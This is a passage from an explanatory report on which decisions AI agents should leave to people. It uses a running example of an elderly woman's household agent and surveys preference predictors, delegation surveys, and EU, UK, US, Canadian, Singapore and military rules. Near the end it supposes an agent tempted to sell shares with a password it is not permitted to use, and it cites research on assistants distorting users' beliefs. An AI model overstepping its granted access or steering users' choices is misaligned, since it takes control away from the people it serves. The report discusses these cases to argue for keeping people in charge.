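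The result depends heavily on the range. If Joan accepted only weights from 0.5 to 0.55, Home B would win every time and the agent would have no reason to ask. Whoever sets the range therefore has a large say in whether the family gets a choice, and a developer's default could take that choice away without anyone noticing. The range should come from Joan, and it should be generous, because an unnecessary conversation is better than letting the agent choose where she lives. The scores should be set with the same care, since an 8 for safety already includes a judgment about how much night nurses matter compared with, say, handrails.

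Wang presents the method as an untested concept and warns that it would probably be slower and more expensive than using one set of weights. The method also only detects hard choices. For Wang, resolving one means coming to prefer an option by rethinking one's goals, and current agents can revise their goals only within rules people have designed. An agent that could revise its goals freely might settle more choices, but it would be harder to predict and might develop goals nobody wanted. The care home doesn't need to take that risk, because Joan can decide.

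### Deciding once, in advance

Some hard choices come up too often, or too urgently, for people to think each one through. They can instead settle the trade-off once, as a policy, and let a system apply it. For example, when a donor's liver becomes available, the sickest patient may be at a distant hospital, but a longer journey puts the organ at more risk.

Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible rules using records of American patients. One rule ranked every candidate by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. With invented figures, suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 600 miles away, and another scores 30 and is 100 miles away:

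- **Penalty of 0.5 points per 100 miles:** 35 − 3 = 32, against 30 − 0.5 = 29.5. The distant patient gets the liver.
- **Penalty of 2 points per 100 miles:** 35 − 12 = 23, against 30 − 2 = 28. The nearby patient gets it.

Once someone has set the penalty for unfairness between regions, a computer can immediately rank the candidate policies. Setting the penalty is the hard part, because it determines how many more deaths and how much more travel to accept for the sake of fairness. Pareto fronts suit this decision because they leave the final choice to people. Bertsimas and colleagues used them to rule out any policy that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, then left policymakers to choose among the rest.

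The United States has been trying to build such a system. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024* (2024) explains that the national transplant network's liver committee began work in December 2021 on a single score for each candidate, which would replace hard boundaries such as whether a patient is inside or outside a given circle. The network invited the public to join a liver "values prioritization exercise" to help the committee rank the factors in the score. In July 2025, the committee's chair reported that the federal agency HRSA had directed a pause, and OPTN (2025) recorded members' concern about losing momentum. Agreeing in advance on how to settle a trade-off can take years, even though it saves time on each later case.

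Joan can do the same on a smaller scale. Her agent books physiotherapy every week, and a sooner appointment often means a longer drive. She could tell it that she will travel up to 20 extra minutes to be seen two days earlier, and it would not need to ask again. A rule like this works because the cases are alike and a poor result means one tiresome afternoon. She can't write one for choosing a care home, because she won't make a series of similar moves.

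### Who may set the weights

Joan can set the weights for her own appointments, but nobody can settle a public trade-off just by committing to one side. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea from a single person to groups with different stakes in a system, and argues that hard choices in the system's design call for open deliberation. It also points out that these groups may compete for power over the outcome.

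Engineers often set the weights on competing priorities by default. In self-driving cars, Wang explains, they adjust the balance between safety, comfort and progress until the car drives reliably in tests. The resulting weights also affect how the car distributes risk between passengers and pedestrians, though no one claims they are a defensible ethical judgment about how to share it.

When an AI learns from past decisions how much weight to give each priority, those weights can be harder to see. In a survey described in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, 41% of respondents wanted an AI to learn from previous human decisions, 35% wanted people to program it with specific objectives, and the rest were neutral. An AI that learned from earlier cases would copy the doctors' trade-offs, including any that nobody had stated or would defend. The public can help choose which factors to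 consider. Most respondents thought that urgency and the chance of survival should count and that past crimes and social disadvantage should not, but this doesn't settle how much weight each factor should get.

A formal process doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will listen to specialists or patients. In a letter to the transplant network, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that a November 2025 decision affecting lung patients went ahead without patient engagement and despite the unanimous opposition of the network's own lung committee. The letter gives only one side of the dispute.

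When a public system allocates donor livers, surgeons can estimate how many a longer journey would ruin, but that estimate doesn't settle how many extra deaths to accept for the sake of equal access in remote areas. People affected by the policy, including waiting patients and families who may donate, should have a say in that decision. A public body that answers to them should then choose the weights, publish them with the expected results, and set a date to review them. The developer should apply those weights and report cases the policy doesn't cover.

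## Decisions that depend on a person's own values

Joan is the one who will live with the result of the decision about her hip, and she doesn't have to weigh other patients' needs, as a transplant network does when it allocates livers. One reason to leave the choice to her is that an agent may misjudge what she values. Another is that choosing may matter in itself, even if the agent knows her perfectly.

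Suppose an agent has read forty years of Joan's letters and predicts her choices correctly 99 times out of 100. If the risk of misjudging her were the only reason to ask, her hip surgery would become an ordinary threshold decision, and a good enough agent could accept or decline it by itself. But if it also matters that Joan chooses for herself, the decision stays with her however good the predictions get. Surgeons already have to ask a patient who can answer, even when they are certain the patient would agree.

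Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, builds on Chang's account of hard choices to explain why it matters that people choose for themselves. On this account, when neither option is best, there is no correct answer to find, and the person settles what kind of life to lead by choosing it. Kozlovski argues that high stakes can't be the reason, because people already let AI systems trade stocks and drive cars. The personal nature of a decision isn't enough either, because if there were a correct answer about which job suits someone best, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the job is theirs.

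This explains why Joan should choose between two care homes when she is torn, but not why she should make the decisions she finds easy. The agent shouldn't refuse the operation for her even if she has dreaded hospitals all her life and would refuse it without a second thought. The reason here is simply that what happens to Joan's body needs her permission, and predicting whether she would give it is not the same as her giving or refusing it.

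### When the patient can't choose

The two reasons usually apply together, so it is hard to judge either alone. They can be considered separately when a patient can no longer choose. Suppose Joan has a severe stroke and cannot communicate, and her doctors ask Carol whether to insert a feeding tube. Joan can't make the decision, so the main problem is working out what she would have wanted.

When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors call making the decision she would have made "substituted judgment." *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what she would have decided from the moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. Often no treatment is medically best, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Ideally, she would have left written instructions, known as an advance directive.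 Most people don't, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

Relatives misjudge a patient's wishes about a third of the time, according to a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. Many also find it very stressful to decide on the patient's behalf.

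A patient preference predictor is a program that estimates what such a patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007, though people usually credit Annette Rid and David Wendler, who made a formal proposal in 2014. They proposed surveying a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health and attitudes, and about the treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which preferences. For Joan, the model might estimate that 70% of similar people would refuse the feeding tube.

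Critics objected that this treats Joan as a typical member of her age group and ignores her own reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalized version. They would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records or interview answers, then use it to predict what she would want. They have not yet finished a prototype.

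### How accurate predictors are

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, with data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants. One version used only demographic facts, another used information that medical records are likely to hold, and a third added more about each person's preferences. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as relatives achieve.

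Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues got a similar result from GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* They generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. Given 28 of these choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of the other 20. It was less accurate when the two treatments were more alike. An accuracy of 70% is modest, since random guessing would get half right, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

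Examples of a person's choices don't always help a language model predict that person's other choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), such examples hardly improved language models' predictions of how a person would allocate kidneys. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information for better predictions, but the language models failed to use it.

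The most optimistic evidence comes from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people and used the transcripts to simulate their answers to a social survey. Earp and colleagues cite an accuracy figure of 85% and suggest that similar accuracy on treatment choices would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time, which is no better than a relative. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the simulations were given the full interview transcripts. A model trained on years of email would have to rely on what it had retained from training.

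### The main objections and replies

Marchegiani argues that personalized predictors face a dilemma. If Joan's emails show what she would want, Carol and the doctors should read the emails, because a prediction leaves out when Joan wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the emails show nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns in the general population but possibly written in Joan's style. Carol could not easily tell such a guess from a well-founded prediction. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's statements for and against a treatment and presents them word for word, with the date and context.

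The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. A hundred remarks about independence, church and hospital food might together show something that no single email does, and a model may be better than a tired relative at combining them. The search tool is still the better design for a household agent. If Carol reads that Joan wrote "never let them do that to me" after visiting a friend in 2019, she can judge how seriously to take it, which she can't do as well with a prediction like "72% likely to refuse".

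Relatives can't be certain what a patient would want either, as Earp and colleagues reasonably reply to some critics who demand certainty from a predictor. The difficulty of checking predictions is a stronger objection. Joan may not recover enough to say whether the prediction was right, and if she does, the illness may have changed her mind. Researchers can test predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined situations, but those people may answer differently when they are ill.

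Another objection is that relatives may find a precise-looking number hard to resist, and may feel they have to prove their case if they disagree with it. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and keep relatives and doctors responsible for the decision. They add that disagreement with the predictor could be useful if it prompts relatives to ask whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own.

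The philosopher Schwan asked whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor her values. For example, they say doctors shouldn't rule out a drip for an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would once have made her refuse it. This is sensible, but it means someone has to decide which of Joan's fears express her values and which conflict with them. A more accurate model of her behavior can't settle that. The same reasoning would be dangerous if Joan were awake, because it would let an agent overrule her refusal on the grounds that it understood her values better than she did.

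The debate therefore supports using predictions as evidence when a patient can't speak, but it doesn't give an agent authority over a patient who can. Joan can answer a question about her hip, so the agent should still ask her even if it predicts she will refuse surgery. It can use the prediction to prepare, for instance by finding out what physiotherapy can realistically achieve.

### Relatives, trustees and doctors already decide for people

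People have long let others make decisions that depend on their values. Joan might tell her surgeon to do whatever he would do for his own mother. She might give Carol a power of attorney, or set up a trust and let the trustee decide which grandchild needs help with college. If these arrangements are acceptable, it can seem arbitrary to forbid her from delegating such decisions to an AI agent that knows her wishes better than any of these people do.

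One reply is that delegating is a choice too. Joan picked Carol, knows how Carol thinks, and can cancel the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, but becomes so when it leaves a person with false beliefs, judgments that aren't authentically hers, or actions that conflict with her values. On this view, Joan may let her agent choose her physiotherapist, and perhaps much more, as long as she understands what she is handing over. Clicking "manage my healthcare" once would not give the agent permission to book surgery.

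Human delegates are also legally accountable in ways that agents are not. A trustee has legal duties to Joan, who can sue if the trustee ignores them, and a doctor can lose a license. Human delegates also vary in their values, whereas Mitic and colleagues found that models often agree on dilemmas that divide people. If thousands of families left treatment decisions to a few models, nearly all the families might get the same answer.

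Delegation between people also has limits. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 doesn't allow anyone to consent to marriage or vote on behalf of a person who lacks the capacity to do so. Existing practice is a good argument against forbidding Joan to delegate personal decisions, but it doesn't show that whoever best predicts her choices is entitled to make them.

### What people want to keep

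Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one randomly chosen scenario from each area. People rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The table gives the results for six of the areas.

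| Area | Average rating | Wanted AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Across all nine areas, people chose "none" for 16% of the tasks and "the entire amount" for 15%, so they usually wanted to share the work. On a five-point scale, they trusted a human worker (3.41) and a human-AI team (3.43) more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

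People who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how it should work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many would let AI do much of a task but keep the final decision themselves. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". About 48% of the usable answers asked the AI to perform the task, and 66% asked it to help or work alongside the person; some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved approval, review or the final say for the person. Respondents weren't asked who should have final authority, so the other 91% may have assumed they would keep it or may not have cared. It is plausible that people want to keep the final say, but this survey is weak evidence for how many do.

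Shao, Zope and colleagues asked similar questions about paid work in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). They collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts judged how much human involvement the same tasks required. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%.

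Workers and experts also rated each task on a five-level scale, from no human involvement to continuous involvement. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers wanted less for the remaining quarter. Equal partnership was the workers' most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose the highest level.

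### Why preferences don't settle the line

People's willingness to delegate may have little to do with whether a decision ought to be theirs. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people wanted more automation when they trusted the AI, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less when they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Once the analysis accounted for these factors, a task's effect on a person's identity or long-term well-being made no measurable difference to how much automation they wanted. People may therefore hand over more decisions as agents become familiar, without deciding that those decisions matter less to them.

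People can also like an arrangement that they later regret. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked Claude to write whole series of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later said things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues accept that this could reflect a lasting wish to defer as well as short-term satisfaction. Either way, a developer who used approval ratings to decide how much autonomy agents should have might give agents more of the decisions that people regret losing.

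Shao and colleagues found that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or thought their jobs depended on. Those interests are legitimate, but the person a task affects most may be a patient or customer, whose interests may differ from the worker's.

Joan's preference carries far more weight in decisions about her own life than any survey. If she enjoys doing her accounts by hand, that is reason enough for the agent to leave them alone, even if most Americans would happily let an agent do theirs. Her preference still has to be informed, and she should be free to change it.

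### Tasks that computers should not have

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. He had written ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that some psychiatrists took it as a step toward automated therapy. He objected to replacing people in any role that involves respect, understanding and love between human beings, and he included judges as well as therapists. (Whether a court or government office owes someone a human decision is also a question of law.)

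Weizenbaum made a related but separate argument that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise. That objection could disappear as the technology improves. His objection to replacing human relationships would remain, though it applies to fewer of Joan's decisions. It is a good reason for a person to be with her when she hears a frightening diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why she should choose her own treatment, since a kind and understanding doctor could also take that choice away.

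In *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission discussion forum, Valente (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle my inbox" and finds that it has committed her to a meeting or a financial arrangement. She authorized the agent but did not make the decision herself. Valente proposes a "non-delegable core" of actions that an agent could never take alone, even if the user agreed. These actions are fully irreversible and also express who a person is. Valente's examples include ending an important relationship, accepting irreversible medical treatment, making high-stakes public statements and signing binding contracts.

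The two criteria are useful, but the examples don't always fit them. An online grocery order is a binding contract but reveals little about who Joan is. Her reply to her sister about an old quarrel would reveal a great deal, although she could apologize for it later. The list also includes irrevocable payments above a limit the user sets, so the user's consent does affect what the ban covers.

Banning delegation even with consent is the most contentious part. The argument for a ban is that people often accept default settings without reading them, and Valente points out that those with the least time or digital skill are the most exposed. But a complete ban would stop Joan from deliberately handing over a decision she finds exhausting. Requiring her specific permission for each kind of decision in the core would prevent most accidental delegation and still leave her free to delegate on purpose.

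### A test for value-dependent decisions

Two questions identify most of the decisions that depend on Joan's values and belong with her.

A decision depends on a person's values if two well-informed people could reasonably choose differently. If they couldn't, the decision is about facts, and the agent can use a threshold. Sometimes it's hard to tell from an instruction which kind of decision it involves. "Find the care home with the most night nurses" has a factual answer, but "find the best care home" doesn't until someone decides what "best" means.

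Suppose an agent makes a decision for Joan without asking her, and correctly guesses what she would have chosen. If she would still object, it is because she wanted to make the choice herself, and the agent should leave that decision to her. If she wouldn't mind, the agent can learn her preference or follow a rule she has set.

| Decision | Could informed people differ? | Would Joan object to a correct guess? | The agent's part |
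|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill | No | No | Pay if it is sure enough |
| Buy tea | Yes | No | Buy what she usually drinks |
| Book physiotherapy | Yes | No | Follow her rule about travel time |
| Answer her sister about a quarrel | Yes | Yes | Find the earlier emails; Joan writes the reply |
| Choose a care home | Yes | Yes | Compare fees, staffing and distance |
| Accept or refuse the hip replacement | Yes | Yes | Gather the medical facts and her questions |

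Joan should answer the second question herself, because the agent could also be wrong about what she would mind. If she isn't sure, the agent should ask her about each decision of that kind until she tells it to stop. An unwanted reply could do her more harm than an unnecessary question about her sister, which takes a minute to answer.

Joan should also decide what care she would want while she is still well. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct. Joan's agent could draft one from her letters, and she could cross out what it got wrong, discuss the rest with Carol and her doctor, and sign it. If she later had a stroke, Carol could follow Joan's own decision wherever the directive covered the situation.

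## What laws, official policies and developers' rules reserve for people

Joan's agent can draft her advance directive, but the document has no force until Joan signs it, and most American states also require witnesses or a notary. Under the law, only Joan can make her will, cast her vote and, while she is able to, give or refuse consent to surgery. If she wants someone else to decide for her, she can give a power of attorney to Carol but not to an AI agent, because an agent is not a legal person.

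An ordinary purchase, by contrast, can be binding even if no person looked at it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows two programs to form a contract on their own. If the agent orders the wrong mattress, Joan can't count on getting out of the contract on the grounds that she never saw the order. The law reserves few of the household's everyday decisions for a person, so Joan and Carol have to decide for themselves most of what the agent may do without them.

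Most rules about automated decisions apply to organizations that make decisions about people, such as lenders, insurers and benefits offices. Some rules require a human to make the decision, so someone has to consider the case even if the person affected does nothing. Others let a machine decide as long as a human can step in, and the person affected may have to complain before anyone looks at the case.

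### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A human must therefore make such decisions unless automation is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

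The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity. If Joan and Carol lived in Dublin, Article 22 would apply to a bank that refused Joan credit but not to their own use of an agent to pay her bills.

Lenders could once argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them because an employee formally made each decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had decided. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had no protection, since the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

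The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and another reads the applicants' bank statements and refuses 60. The ruling clearly covers the first lender's scores and probably not the second's. The judges gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, so a lender in between can't be sure whether the ruling covers its scores.

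The EU may soon widen one exception. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have shared some of that concern, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes a compromise text that apparently dropped the changes to the article's structure.

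The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept a narrower change, under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then use the contract exception, although applicants would keep their right to human intervention. The member states announced an agreed position on the package on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the 2018 version of Article 22 remains the law.

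The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Article 22 in British law with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. An organization may now make most significant decisions by machine without relying on one of the three exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so the rules would still apply to a lender whose employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal.

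### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

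The article generally requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person make each decision. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for some police and border uses.

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services must now comply from December 2, 2027, and systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A system that decides who qualifies for public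 benefits would be high-risk, but an agent that pays household bills probably would not.

### American rules on automated decisions and insurance denials

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the rules depend on the state and the subject. From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations will generally require larger businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare to notify people beforehand and let them opt out. In many cases, a business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result.

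California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This test is more practical than Britain's requirement of "meaningful" human involvement because a regulator can check each part.

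Health insurance has stricter rules. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Software may only help with that decision. A 2025 Texas law bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

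At 81, Joan is probably on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. If she has a private Medicare Advantage plan, federal rules require a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review her case before the plan refuses her hip replacement as medically unnecessary.

All these insurance rules reserve refusals for people but let insurers automate approvals. This makes sense because wrongly approving Joan's operation costs the insurer money it can afford, while wrongly refusing it leaves her in pain. The agent's limits can follow the same pattern. For example, it could accept a routine appointment for Joan but would need her permission to cancel one.

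### Canada's impact levels

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a system's impact level determines when a person must be involved. The directive applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department completes a questionnaire about the planned system, and the score places the system at one of four levels.

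| Level | Typical effects on people | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | 0–25% | The system |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | 76–100% | A person |

The Guaranteed Income Supplement is a monthly payment to Canadian pensioners with low incomes. If a department used a system that could stop payments to anyone it classifies as earning too much, an error could cause a pensioner to fall behind on her rent and lose her apartment, and repaying her six months later wouldn't get it back. That fits the description of Level III, so a person must make the final decision. A more limited system that renewed payments automatically from tax returns and sent every proposed cut to an employee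 would probably belong at Level I or II.

The scoring can produce an odd result. Departments also answer questions about safeguards, such as consultation and testing, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. With invented figures:

- **Before the reduction:** 58%, which is Level III. A person must decide.
- **After the reduction:** 58% × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is Level II. The system may decide.

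Good safeguards make a wrongful cut less likely, but a pensioner who suffers one can still lose her apartment. Cox's criticism of risk matrices applies here too, since a single score can hide a rare but ruinous error. Still, unlike the European and Californian rules, the directive settles before a system goes into use whether a person must make the decision. A pensioner can therefore benefit from the rule without knowing about it or complaining.

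### Singapore's framework for agents

The other rules were written when automated systems mainly scored and sorted people. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers systems that take actions. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents, and those organizations remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

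The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, name the people accountable for it, and decide which actions need human approval. Its suggestions include final decisions in fields such as healthcare, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments, and unusual behavior, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. It also allows for users to set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

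Joan's household could use this list almost unchanged, but if every payment needed approval, someone would again have to approve each electricity bill. The framework is more useful as a list of actions to consider for approval than as a list of actions that always need it.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy doesn't require a human in the loop, although it is often described that way.

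The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon may still comply with the directive. For example, a ship's captain might switch on a defense system that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down faster than anyone could approve each shot. The captain exercises judgment by deciding when and where to use the system, what it may fire at and for how long. A 2018 government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

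The department controls these weapons mainly through testing and review. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if there is an urgent military need, and Congress requires notice of any waiver. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon outright, and it doesn't cover cyber weapons.

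Critics of autonomous weapons often ask for a stronger standard, "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group. Within a year it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Governments broadly like the idea, but they haven't agreed on a definition, and it isn't part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticized the phrase as subjective and ambiguous, but "appropriate" is equally open to that criticism.

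The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more fully in 2018. They started from a theory that a person is morally responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. From this they derived two conditions for weapons. The weapon must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who deploy it, for example by holding fire when soldiers surrender. Someone must also understand the weapon well enough to be properly responsible for what it does.

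Meaningful human control is a better standard than counting approvals, though it is harder to verify. An operator who approves 80 strikes an hour from a list of coordinates is in the loop but may meet neither condition for such control, while a commander who limits a well-tested weapon to an empty stretch of sea might meet both without approving any individual shot. Liu and Xu call meaningful human control more a philosophy of control than a theory that engineers can apply directly.

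After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's published account as calling for AI to remain "always under human control", a broader phrase that doesn't mention weapons. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

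By contrast, when President Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House stated in writing that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers less, but its text is public and specifies which decision is reserved for people. Bessent's word, "involved", could describe anything from choosing a target to watching a screen.

### Which rules require a person to decide

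| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human decision by default; a chance to intervene if the contract or consent exception applies | In force; changes under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A chance to intervene, with tighter limits for sensitive data | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to override or stop the system; two people to confirm most remote biometric matches | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
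| California privacy regulations | An opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions | Applies from January 2027 |
| California and Texas health insurance laws | A human decision to deny care | In force |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Review by a health professional before a medical denial | In force |
| Canada's directive | A human decision at Levels III and IV | In force |
| Singapore's framework | Human approval for actions the organization selects | Voluntary |
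| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgment, which need not mean approving each target | In force |

### What developers tell their models

AI developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Suppose Joan tells her agent never to let her checking account go overdrawn. One evening the rent is due, the account is $300 short, and the only money available is in shares that the agent has no permission to sell, although it has the broker's password.

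Microsoft's draft gives the clearest answer. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the company ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, so if the agent couldn't reach anyone, it would leave the shares alone and let the account go overdrawn. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

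Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment but would lead to much the same result. Anthropic asks Claude to stay within limits set by the people it works for, and to avoid high-stakes actions that they have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. It would rather Claude report that it can't see a way to do a task than get around a safeguard. Because waiting slows the work, Anthropic also asks Claude to look for ways to put a question to someone during long tasks and continue with other work in the meantime. Claude should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. Joan's agent would message Carol about the shares and finish sorting the mail while it waited.

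In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that a model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight, and that instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. In a 2025 edition, it had dealt with this kind of case more directly, by telling models to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy and check with the user before going beyond it. Both approaches should protect the shares in Joan's case, since she withheld permission to sell them, which is a good sign that she doesn't want them sold.

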